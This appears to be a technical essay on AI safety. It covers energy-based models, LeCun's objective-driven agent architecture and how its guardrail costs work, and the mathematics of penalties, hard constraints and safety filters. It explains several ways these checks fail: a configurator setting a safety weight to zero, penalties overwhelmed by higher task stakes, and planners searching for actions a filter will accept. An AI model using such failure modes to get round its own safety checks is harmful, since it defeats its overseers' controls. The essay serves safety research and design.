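Unlike a network that returns only its final answer, an energy-based model lets people see the energy of any answer they enter. An engineer can give an Energy-Based Transformer two possible continuations of a sentence and see which has the lower energy, or follow the energy through every step of a search. The slope of the energy also shows which small change to an answer would lower its energy fastest.

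Gladstone and colleagues found that easily predictable words such as "the" reached lower energies than harder ones such as "fox", and that familiar text had lower energies than random text. A high energy could therefore be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. But energy has no fixed scale. Adding 100 to the energy of every answer to one question would not change which answer the search selects, so the theory only supports comparing the energies of answers to the same question.

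In a model trained to predict text, a word has low energy if it is likely to come next, based on the training text. If a false statement is more common in that text than its correction, the false statement may well have the lower energy, so even an accurate reading of both energies doesn't show the user which statement is true.

Ordinary language models allow some of the same inspection, since they can compute a probability for any text. Reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, also allow some of it. Gladstone and colleagues describe them as energy-based models with the sign reversed.

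Knowing the energies of individual answers is not enough to understand the function that computes them. For example, (y² − 4)² and (y² − 4)²(y − 7)² are both zero at the correct answers, 2 and −2, and large at 0, 1 and 3. Someone who checks only these five values will find nothing wrong with the second function, but it is also zero at 7, so a search that starts nearby will return the wrong answer 7.

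The false valley is easy to see in the formula because the factor (y − 7) is written there, but a trained network has no such factor. The networks that Gladstone and colleagues trained have up to 800 million weights, and people can't find all the low points by reading the weights. They can't test every answer either, since there are more than 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. A learned energy function therefore largely fails the readability test from the first section. People can rank two outcomes by running the network on both, but this won't reveal dangerous outcomes that they never thought to enter.

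Some newer designs make even individual energies harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' model assigns energies to internal states, which are long lists of numbers that represent partly solved puzzles, and converts the final state into an answer. To find the energy of a particular Sudoku solution, a person would first have to find an internal state that produces it, and different states that produce the same solution might have different energies.

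In other designs, the energy doesn't fully determine the search. *NRGPT* (2025) presents a language model that moves its internal representations of words across an energy landscape. This movement is gradient descent only under certain conditions, and the models that meet them don't necessarily perform best. A designer who wants the most accurate model may therefore have to accept a weaker connection between the energy people can read and the answer the system returns.

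## LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Objective-driven AI plans like a model predictive controller, using a world model trained as an energy-based model. LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He calls the work a position paper and claims little novelty for the individual ideas, which he aimed to assemble into a complete agent.

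### Six modules and a cost in two parts

The agent has six modules:

- *Perception* turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions, and fills in what the sensors miss.
- The *cost module* gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls its energy or "discomfort".
- The *actor* is the planner.
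- The *short-term memory* stores states together with their costs.
- The *configurator* adjusts the other five modules for the task at hand and sets subgoals.

The cost module adds up two kinds of terms:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The IC terms form the *intrinsic cost*, which designers set and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery. He also suggests drives such as curiosity, enjoying praise from people and finding their pain unpleasant. A designer could write the battery term as a formula, because the robot measures its charge. But no sensor measures a person's pain, so that term would need a trained network to recognize it. Freezing the network after training would make the term immutable but no easier to interpret.

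The TC terms form the *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Like the terminal cost in model predictive control, it accounts for what happens after the planner's horizon. Suppose a robot's battery is at 20 percent at noon and runs out at two o'clock. The critic retrieves the noon state from memory, along with the high cost that followed, and adjusts its weights to predict that cost. The planner can then avoid a 20 percent charge without simulating the next two hours. But the planner minimizes the critic's estimates along with the fixed terms, so a badly trained critic can lead to bad plans even if every fixed term is right.

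The configurator sets the weights u and v, so that the agent can concentrate on different goals at different times. This weakens the protection that fixed terms provide, because a safety term has no effect if the configurator sets its weight to zero, even if its formula is unchanged. LeCun suggests that the configurator should adjust the intrinsic cost only through these weights, since anything more complex could make the agent's drives and guardrails hard to control. A designer could go further and fix the weights of the guardrails.

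### A world model that ignores the leaves

LeCun expects the world model to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades. He wants it to learn mostly from video, because he thinks text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. In his 2024 slides, he estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 50 times as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model. He still leads with that comparison, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in Paris.

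A model that tries to predict every pixel of a video has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and seldom useful. LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). In training, an encoder network turns a video clip into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and a second encoder does the same with the next clip. A predictor then estimates the second representation from the first, and the energy is the size of its error. Because the system never has to reconstruct the pixels, the encoders can omit unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf.

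Some uncertain outcomes matter too much to leave out of the representation. Suppose a car is approaching a fork, and the representation of the next clip is −1 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right. A predictor that can give only one answer would return the average, 0, as regression did with the two square roots. LeCun therefore gives the predictor an extra input, a *latent variable*, which stands for whatever the first clip doesn't reveal. The predictor returns −1 for one value of this variable and 1 for the other, so a planner can try both values to see both futures.

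A JEPA can also collapse, for instance if both encoders return 0 for every clip. VICReg, one of the training methods LeCun favours, prevents this by requiring each number in the representation to vary from clip to clip. It also reduces the correlation between the numbers, so that they don't all carry the same information. Training must also limit how much information the latent variable carries, because the predictor could otherwise get a perfect score by copying the answer from it.

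Leaving out detail can make the system less safe, because the guardrail terms take the representation as their input and can't penalize anything the encoder has dropped. LeCun writes that the design of the encoders and the predictor implicitly determines what gets dropped. An encoder that drops details because they are hard to predict might ignore the movement of a leaf, but also that of a child standing between two parked cars. He suggests training the system to predict chosen quantities from its representations, which would force it to keep the relevant information, but only about hazards that somebody thought to include.

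Plans made this way are also harder for people to check, because a predicted future is a list of numbers rather than a picture. The 2024 slides include pictures that a separately trained network reconstructed from a JEPA's representations, but anyone who relies on such pictures has to trust that network too.

### From New York to Paris

LeCun illustrates planning with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. Nobody could plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements, because ten hours of travel at ten movements per second would take 360,000 of them. The planner therefore works at several levels, each with a world model. Higher levels make rougher predictions that reach further ahead.

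For an agent with this architecture, the trip would start as follows:

1. The configurator sets the task cost to the distance from Paris. Perception encodes the current state in detail, as sitting in an office chair, and more abstractly, as being at the university.
2. The top level searches over abstract actions and finds that going to the airport and catching a plane has the lowest predicted cost.
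3. The predicted state "at the airport" becomes a goal for the level below, whose cost is now the distance to the airport.
4. That level finds a plan to go down to the street and take a taxi. Lower levels turn this into standing up, walking to the door and so on, down to individual movements.
5. The agent makes the first movement, observes the result, stores the new state and its cost in memory, and plans again.

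Guardrail costs apply at every level and to every predicted state, not just the last one. A plan to reach the airport on time in a speeding taxi would therefore have a low task cost but a high guardrail cost.

The agent can't know in advance how bad the traffic will be or whether a taxi will stop, so latent variables represent these unknowns. If each of ten steps can turn out in three ways, there are 59,049 possible futures, and the planner has to sample from them. It also needs a rule for weighing them. Suppose one route to the airport always takes 60 minutes, while another takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 150 minutes otherwise. The second route is faster on average, at 51 minutes, but one time in ten the agent would miss a flight that leaves in two hours. In LeCun's slides, the agent can plan for either the average or the worst case. The choice matters a great deal for guardrails,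 because a plan that does well on average can still have a small chance of disaster.

The example describes what a finished system would do. In the 2022 paper, LeCun calls planning at several levels a largely unsolved problem and leaves open how the configurator could learn to divide a task into subgoals.

### When planning becomes habit

LeCun calls this kind of planning *Mode-2*, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thought. Mode-2 planning takes a lot of computation. The agent has only one world model, which it must configure for each task, so it can plan only one complex task at a time.

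In the faster *Mode-1*, a policy network takes the current state and returns an action in a single pass, without using the world model or the cost. To train it, the agent first plans in Mode-2, then adjusts the policy's weights until its output is close to the planned action. LeCun (2022) calls this "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1" in lecture slides from April of that year. An agent can run many such policies at once, and it can also use a policy's output as the first guess for a new search.

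In Mode-1, an objective-driven agent chooses its actions with a trained policy instead of by minimizing an objective. This is the kind of system that LeCun's design is supposed to improve on. The cost module still scores the current state, but the score is only stored in memory and doesn't influence the action. The guardrails affect behaviour only to the extent that the policy has learned to imitate plans that respected them.

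The water tank from the section on model predictive control shows how this can fail. Its planner never moves the level by more than 1, the pump's limit. Suppose a simple policy learns by imitating the planner at levels between 4 and 6. The planner's move there is 0.6(5 − x), so the policy learns this formula and matches the planner exactly at those levels. When the tank is empty, the planner adds 1, but the policy outputs 3. The policy hasn't learned the limit because the planner never reached it in the training examples.

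A policy trained to imitate the planner only approximates it, and people can't easily check where the approximation becomes poor. The stored rules of explicit model predictive control, by contrast, reproduce the planner's moves exactly and include every limit. Changing a guardrail also doesn't affect the imitating policy until it is retrained.

The agent could address this problem by checking each Mode-1 action against the guardrails before carrying it out, or by using its policies only as first guesses for a search. Both remedies require extra computation, which Mode-1 is meant to avoid. LeCun's comparison with human skills suggests that a mature agent would do much of its work in this mode, as an experienced driver does.

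### "Safe by construction"

LeCun's argument that the architecture can be safe depends on its fixed objective terms. In the 2024 slides, he defines guardrail objectives as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and writes that they can make systems "safe by construction". He expects future AI to be subservient to people because people "will design its goals and guardrails". In his view, trained language models can only imitate the behaviour in their training data.

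The argument is strongest on readability and ease of change, because designers who write the task cost can inspect it and replace it without retraining the agent. The guardrails are harder to change. In the 2022 paper, LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or to "external modifications", to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. This would stop an attacker, or the agent itself, from weakening a guardrail, but it would also stop the owner from repairing a faulty one.

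LeCun proposes getting the objectives right through trial and error in isolated test systems. He compares this to making laws, which people have long used to govern humans and organizations. But legislators amend laws when someone finds a loophole, so the comparison fits immutable guardrails only if developers can revise them between versions and lock them during use. Relying on trial and error also suggests a weaker claim than "safe by construction", since developers will get some guardrails wrong along the way.

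The wording of the claim has shifted too. In the slides, guardrails are costs that the planner minimizes together with the task cost, which makes them soft constraints. If missing the flight to Paris has a cost of 100 and speeding in a taxi has a cost of 20, the agent will speed to catch the flight. AMI Labs, the company LeCun has since founded, describes systems that plan actions "to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". In mathematics, "subject to" introduces a hard constraint, and a planner with such a constraint against speeding would miss the flight. In his 2026 reply to Bengio, LeCun asks for systems that can only fulfil their goals within guardrails, which also sounds like a hard constraint.

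The two versions differ for a passenger in the taxi, though LeCun may regard them as equivalent, and a sentence on a company website isn't a specification.

### What remains unspecified

LeCun specifies some parts of the design in much more detail than others. The 2022 paper gives equations for the JEPA and its training, a seven-step planning procedure and a method for training the critic. For the intrinsic cost, it gives the weighted sum and a list of examples. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module and the structure of the memory "somewhat fuzzy". He also doubts that gradient descent will always find a good plan, because the predicted cost may change abruptly with the actions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary of the proposal published before the paper, lists training the critic as another open question.

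Two of the unsolved problems listed in LeCun's 2024 slides bear directly on safety. One is learning cost modules, for instance by giving a low cost to behaviour that people have demonstrated. A guardrail learned this way would have the weaknesses of any learned energy function, including low points that nobody knows about. The other is planning with an inaccurate world model, where LeCun wants to prevent bad plans in "uncertain parts of the space". Until someone solves this second problem, an agent can break a perfectly written guardrail because its world model wrongly predicts that it won't.

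The phrase "safe by construction" describes a system LeCun hopes to build. It would need cost terms that detect harm and a world model that predicts it, and he lists the methods for obtaining both as unfinished research.

### Do errors in language models compound?

LeCun also argues that the main alternative can't be made safe. Language models produce text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

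P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001, the result is about 37 percent when n is 1,000 tokens and below 1 percent when n is 5,000. LeCun concludes in the 2024 slides that language models "are not controllable" and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, that they are permanent and that the model gets only one attempt. Changing any one of these assumptions gives a very different result for the same 1,000 tokens and the same average error rate:

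| Assumption | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Independent, permanent errors and one attempt | 37% |
| All errors fall on the hardest tenth of questions | 90% |
| After an error, each new token has a 5% chance of putting the answer right | 98% |
| Ten independent attempts and a perfect checker | 99% |

In the second row, the error rate is 0.01 on hard questions and zero on all others, so the model fails almost every hard question and answers the rest correctly. In the third row, the text is either on track or off track, and the chance of being on track settles at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or about 98 percent, however long the text becomes. The exponential decline comes entirely from the assumption that a model can never recover from a mistake.

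Models can recover from a mistake if they notice it. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and change the faulty line. In 2026, language models completed programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens and e is 0.001, the formula gives a chance of success of less than one in 10⁴³. To succeed half the time, a model could make no more than about one permanent error in 144,000 tokens. Either the models had become that accurate or, more plausibly, they corrected many of their errors as they worked.

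LeCun and Manyika discuss systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to choose the best, as in the last row of the table. LeCun accepts that this is a form of search, though a "very primitive" one, and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. Adding such a search might be the major redesign he had in mind. If so, the argument applies to few of the systems people now use for long tasks.

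Errors can compound in LeCun's own architecture too, because a planner that looks 50 steps ahead feeds each prediction of its world model into the next. Model predictive control corrects for this by measuring the real state after every move and planning again. A language model can correct its errors in a similar way by running a program and reading the error message.

Compounding errors are still a problem where a model has no reliable way to check its work, as with a long factual report. But the formula is only about correctness, and a model could complete a long task without a mistake and still do something its user never wanted. The success of language models at long tasks therefore undermines the argument from compounding errors but doesn't show that the models are controllable. LeCun's other objection, that nobody can open a language model and find a written objective to edit, doesn't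 depend on the formula.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build systems of this kind at a new company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that the company had raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. The deal valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money. According to Observer, the round was the largest seed round in European history. LeCun is executive chairman. The chief executive is Alex LeBrun, who co-founded the medical AI company Nabla, AMI's first partner.

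AMI's website lists industrial process control first among its intended applications, followed by automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. Process control is a natural place to start because many plants already use model predictive control, and a learned world model might handle processes that engineers find hard to describe with equations. Customers can also compare a new controller with an existing one that has a written objective and a long operating record.

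The company has not yet offered such a comparison. Its website describes what its models should be able to do but lists no released system. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* describes it as a research organization that doesn't expect to have a product to sell for around five years. Meta had earlier released the code for V-JEPA, a version of the JEPA trained on video, but V-JEPA is only part of the architecture and can't be used to test the safety case because it has no configurator or guardrail costs.

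## What the mathematics says about guardrails

LeCun's guardrail terms are penalties that the planner adds to the task cost. A designer can also impose a limit through a hard constraint on the search or a separate safety filter that checks each action after the planner chooses it. A small example shows how these methods differ. Suppose a system chooses a number x to minimize the task cost (x − 5)², and values above 3 are unsafe. Without a guardrail, the system chooses 5.

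### Penalties and their weights

A *linear penalty* adds w(x − 3) to the cost whenever x exceeds 3, where w is the penalty's weight. Above the limit, the slope of the total cost is 2(x − 5) + w. With a weight of 2, this slope is zero at x = 4, so the best x is 4, which halves the excess. With a weight of 4 or more, the best x is exactly 3.

The threshold is 4 because, at x = 3, the task cost falls at a rate of 4 per unit increase in x. Mathematicians call this rate the constraint's *multiplier*. If the penalty rises at least as fast, crossing the limit no longer reduces the total cost. With a weight of 4, the total cost above the limit is (x − 3)² + 4, which is lowest at the limit.

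A penalty is *exact* if it gives the same answer as a hard constraint. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, proves the general rule that a linear penalty is exact if its weight exceeds the multiplier. The proof assumes that the gain per unit of distance past the limit never exceeds the multiplier, however large the crossing. Suppose the task cost had an isolated dip of 200 at x = 13. With a weight of 4, the total cost there would be 64 − 200 + 40 = −96, so the system would choose 13. The weight would have to exceed 14 to prevent this, although the multiplier calculated from the slope at the limit would still be 4. A learned cost can contain undetected dips like this.

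A *quadratic penalty*, w(x − 3)², is never exact in this example. A weight of 9 gives 3.2 and a weight of 99 gives 3.02, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero near the limit while the task still rewards a higher x. *Convergence Rate Estimates for Penalty Methods Revisited* (Izmailov and Solodov, 2022) describes the same pattern in general, with an error that is at worst inversely proportional to the weight under standard conditions. Engineers often use quadratic penalties anyway because a controller with hard limits can be left with no permitted plan, as *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) explains. With a quadratic penalty, a vehicle's planned path may cut slightly into the forbidden zone around an obstacle unless the designer enlarges the zone.

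### When the stakes grow

Now suppose someone changes the task target from 5 to 50 and leaves the guardrail alone:

| Guardrail | x with a target of 5 | x with a target of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 |
| Linear penalty, weight 2 | 4 | 49 |
| Linear penalty, weight 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 9 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| Hard constraint | 3 | 3 |

The linear penalty that worked perfectly for the first task hardly affects the second, because the multiplier has risen from 4 to 94. The quadratic penalty restrains x more, since its slope rises with the excess, but it still allows more than twice the safe value. Giving the task more weight has the same effect as moving the target farther away. If the target stays at 5 but the task cost counts ten times as much, the multiplier is 40, and a linear weight of 4 gives x = 4.8.

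A penalty can therefore pass every test on modest tasks and fail on an important one. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose agent whose guardrail weights stay fixed while its users choose the tasks. To set the weights safely, the designer would need to know an upper limit on how much breaking each guardrail could improve the objective on any future task.

Even in a controller with a single task, the multiplier changes with the state of the plant. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) notes that the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all feasible starting states, and that engineers generally don't know this maximum in advance, so they adjust the weight by trial. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) proposed a way to calculate a sufficient weight. But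 *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* (Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini, 2023) reports that Kerrigan and Maciejowski judged their own method computationally intensive, because it has to list every combination of limits that a plan might run into.

Choosing an enormous weight doesn't fully solve the problem. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) points out that as the weight grows, the solver eventually can't detect changes in the task cost. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a difference of 1 in the task cost is lost when added to a penalty of 10²⁰.

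### Hard constraints and impossible demands

With a hard constraint, the planner considers only values up to 3, so it returns 3 however distant the target, and the designer has no weight to set incorrectly. But the constraint applies to the x that the model predicts. If the true x is 0.5 higher, a plan at the limit produces 3.5. Optimizing for the task makes this failure more likely because it moves the plan to the limit, where any underestimate of x violates the constraint. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.5 can set the planner's limit at 2.5, which is the idea behind the tubes used in robust control.

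A disturbance can also leave the search with no permitted plan, as the burst pipe did in the water tank. In this example, that happens if x can change by at most 1 per step and something pushes it to 6.

One remedy is to drop the limit for the first few steps, until x can get back below 3. This brings x back as early as possible, but Falsone and colleagues warn that the violations on the way may be large. Another remedy is to replace the hard constraint with a linear penalty on violations. They prove that as the penalty's weight grows, the relaxed controller comes to match the original wherever the original has a solution. Where the original has none, the relaxed controller first minimizes the total violation and only then optimizes for the task.

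*Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) explains that relaxing limits can also invalidate the proof that the controller is stable. The proof relies on a falling cost function, and it no longer works if the controller can freely end its plans outside the terminal set. The paper's controller keeps the limits on its actuators hard and relaxes the terminal set only to a larger set in which stability can still be proved.

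If two limits conflict, the designer has to choose which one takes priority. Suppose a second guardrail requires x to be at least 4, while the first still requires at most 3. With a linear weight of 10 on each, every x from 3 to 4 has the same total penalty, so the task cost decides. That cost is lowest at 4, so the system chooses 4 and violates only the first guardrail. With weights of 10 on the first and 1 on the second, the system chooses 3 instead. Plant engineers often rank their limits explicitly so that the task cost doesn't determine which one is violated.

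### Filters that slow down near the limit

A safety filter changes the planner's output but not the planner. If the planner proposes 5, the filter replaces it with 3. The filter doesn't use the task cost, so setting the target to 50 would not change the result.

The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) also works with any control algorithm, deciding in real time whether to apply or modify each command. A trained policy with no written goal can therefore have the same protection as a planner. This slightly weakens the case for objective-driven systems, because their guardrails may be enforceable without an explicit task objective.

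When x changes over time, a filter has to act before the limit is reached. One method uses a *control barrier function*, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed with cars in mind. Suppose each action u changes x by u:

1. The designer writes a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. Here h(x) = 3 − x, the distance left.
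2. The designer also chooses how much of that distance the system may use up in one step, for example half. The permitted actions are then those with u ≤ 0.5(3 − x).
3. At each step, the planner proposes an action.
4. The filter searches for the permitted action closest to the proposal and carries it out.

If x is 1 and the planner proposes a move of 4 to reach its target, the filter reduces the move to 1. The next moves are 0.5 and 0.25, and x approaches 3 without passing it. In continuous time the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α sets how quickly the system may approach the limit. The filter is itself a small run-time optimizer with its own objective. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes it as a search, among the actions that meet this condition, for the one with the smallest squared difference from the proposal.

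A system that starts in the safe set is guaranteed to stay there, provided the model is right. If the model omits a disturbance that adds 0.25 to x at every step, x climbs to 3.5 before the filter's corrections balance the disturbance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a set somewhat larger than the one the designer chose.

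The method also needs every state to have at least one available action that meets the condition. Suppose x is now a vehicle's position in metres, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. At x = 2 and a speed of 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to stop, so it will reach 4 whatever the filter does. The car that drove too close to the wall was in the same situation, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

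The function 3 − x doesn't work for this vehicle because it ignores speed. Subtracting the braking distance as well gives 3 − x − v²/2, where v is the speed, and a filter based on this function brakes in time. For more complicated machines, finding a suitable function is hard. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the filter's search may have no solution when safety conflicts with the actuators' limits. They derive tests that detect this for linear systems.

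### Working backwards from failure

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the set of states from which the system can still avoid failure, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. It needs a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure, and a world model f that gives the next state. It then solves

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a))}.

V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does everything possible to stay safe from now on. For the braking vehicle, the margin is 3 − x. At x = 2 and a speed of 2 metres per second, V is −1, because even with full braking the vehicle stops one metre past the limit. At x = 0.5 and the same speed, it can stop at 2.5, so V is 0.5.

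The computation starts with V equal to ℓ at every state and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The first pass marks the states from which every action leads straight to failure, the second marks those from which every action leads to a marked state, and so on. At run time, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is positive there, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V.

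This kind of filter interferes as little as possible, but steps in at the last moment and takes over completely. A barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues combine the two in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) by turning a computed safe set into a barrier function, with one setting that controls how early the filter intervenes. They also train a faster approximation of the filter, but their formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

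### Learning what a spill looks like

Both methods normally require someone to write the margin as a formula, which is easy for a distance and nearly impossible for a spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a *latent safety filter*, which applies reachability to the learned representation inside a world model. They tested it on a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles:

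1. They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without a spill, and in 150 it spilled sweets.
2. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to recognize one from the representation. The classifier's output serves as the margin.
3. They used reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions to approximate V, together with a policy for steering away from spills. An exact computation is impossible for representations this large.
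4. Fifteen times a second, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and hands control to the safe policy if V is 0.3 or lower. The threshold is above zero to allow for errors and delays.

They first paired the filter with a policy that had never learned to avoid spills, because its demonstrations used a sealed bag. Without the filter, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in three of those it spilled only one. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

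A simulated task compares the latent filter with penalties more directly. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling them still did so in 36 percent of 50 trials, even after the researchers had tuned the weights. Adding the latent filter reduced this to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent. With an alternative filter, which estimated the risk of failure, the robot toppled red blocks in 22 percent of trials at the strictest setting and left the task unfinished in 70 percent. The latent filter performed best, but it still failed in one trial out of five, which is too often to count as a hard constraint.

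Nakamura (2025) later found, in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, that classifiers like this one produce values that change abruptly, which makes them unsuitable as barrier functions. Training for smoother values allowed gradual corrections and doubled the task completion rate compared with filters that switch to a separate safe policy.

### A filter for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues (proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI), applies the same approach to agents that read and write text. Most guardrails for language models classify an output as harmful and block it. But refusing to act can be dangerous too, as when the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. The paper's filter, ReGuard, also supplies a safe action to take instead.

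ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion weights. Reinforcement learning in a simulator trains it to estimate how close an agent will come to failure if the agent takes a given action and then acts as safely as it can. In a shopping task, for instance, the distance from failure is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

In one test, an agent had to bring a cart of seven items worth $469.89 below $50 by removing at most five. An unprotected model used all five removals and ended at $118.98, with a $101.99 item still in the cart. None of its early removals broke a rule, but together they made success impossible. ReGuard ended at $40.94. Over eight different carts, ReGuard succeeded in seven and the unprotected model in five. GPT-4o also succeeded in seven without special training, so this small test doesn't show that the method was necessary.

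The evidence from simulated driving is stronger. When ReGuard steered the car itself from a text description, it crashed or left the road in 18.8 percent of runs, compared with 13.2 percent for a filter that had the car's exact position. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, failed in 59.4 percent. Pandya and colleagues also trained a conventional guardrail to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery policy hardly helped, because it often predicted the crash too late to avoid the obstacle.

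ReGuard's own alarm, however, flagged only 56 percent of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail to save the car, so it often let the agent continue when it should have stepped in.

In another test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated human driver. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 percent when the driver ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could identify the safe action.

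### Conditions on the guarantees

All these guarantees depend on a world model. The Skittles filter worked with bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the system recognized the new bags as similar but that its world model, trained only on Skittles, mispredicted how the stiffer bags would move. They state that their method has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that predicted that a robot entering a dangerous region would jump straight to a safe one, so a filter relying on that prediction would approve the action.

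A filter can detect some of these errors by comparing its predictions with what happens. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that went 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery area. Existing latent filters let it crash. One of them checked whether several predictions agreed, but it missed the error because they agreed and were all wrong. The new filter measures how far each prediction missed and, if the errors grow, assumes the worst outcome within a larger range. It steered the car away in time. Its guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds that range, not how often the car crashes.

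The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the current state. Suppose an encoder rounds x to the nearest whole number. The safe value 2.8 and the unsafe value 3.2 both become 3, so a filter that receives only the rounded number must accept both or reject both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that this problem sets a minimum number of safe actions a filter must reject to catch every unsafe one in the data, assuming it treats similar cases alike. In their navigation task, the filter with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels rejected the fewest safe actions, and the planner using it reached the most goals. This suggests that a guardrail should not rely on the planner's own representation, although it does in LeCun's design.

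Their filter comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose 99 known unsafe actions are set aside and scored for danger, and the filter rejects any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. The filter will then accept a new unsafe action with a probability of at most 5 percent. This holds even for a poor classifier, which will cause the filter to reject more safe actions. But the new unsafe actions must come from the same distribution as the 99, and a planner that searches for actions the filter will accept could easily violate that condition. Even if the condition holds, a filter at the 5 percent limit will accept an average of one in every 20 unsafe actions proposed.

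Finally, someone has to define the unsafe set. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify it at run time with a picture of what to avoid, which makes the guardrail easier to change. But a picture can't always express what people mean by safe. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) describes using trained classifiers as barrier functions to try to keep inappropriate content out of generated images. The classifiers didn't reliably match the intended boundary, and the paper concludes that no formal guarantee about the intended meaning of safety is possible in such cases. Even an exact definition can omit something important. In the shopping test, any cart below $50 counted as safe, whether or not it contained what the user wanted to buy.

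## Sampling low-energy answers versus minimizing energy

Any objective can score some answers wrongly, and a system that minimizes it will choose a wrongly scored answer whenever that answer scores lowest. One proposed remedy is to choose at random among answers with fairly low scores. Spreading the choice across these answers makes the system less likely to pick the one on which the objective is most mistaken.

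### Temperature

The most common rule for such a random choice is the *Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution*, which comes from physics. It gives an answer y with energy E(y) the probability

p(y) = exp(−βE(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−βE) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β determines how much the energy matters. If β is 0, every answer is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the lowest energies, and in the limit of infinite β the system simply minimizes. Physicists call 1/β the *temperature*.

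Suppose a system has 10,000 candidates. Of these, 100 are good and have an energy of −5. One is bad, but the objective wrongly gives it −10. The other 9,899 are harmless but useless, with an energy of 0.

| Setting | Good | Bad | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| β = 0.5 | 10.8% | 1.3% | 87.9% |
| β = 1 | 31.7% | 47.1% | 21.2% |
| β = 2 | 0.5% | 99.5% | less than 0.01% |
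| Minimization | 0% | 100% | 0% |

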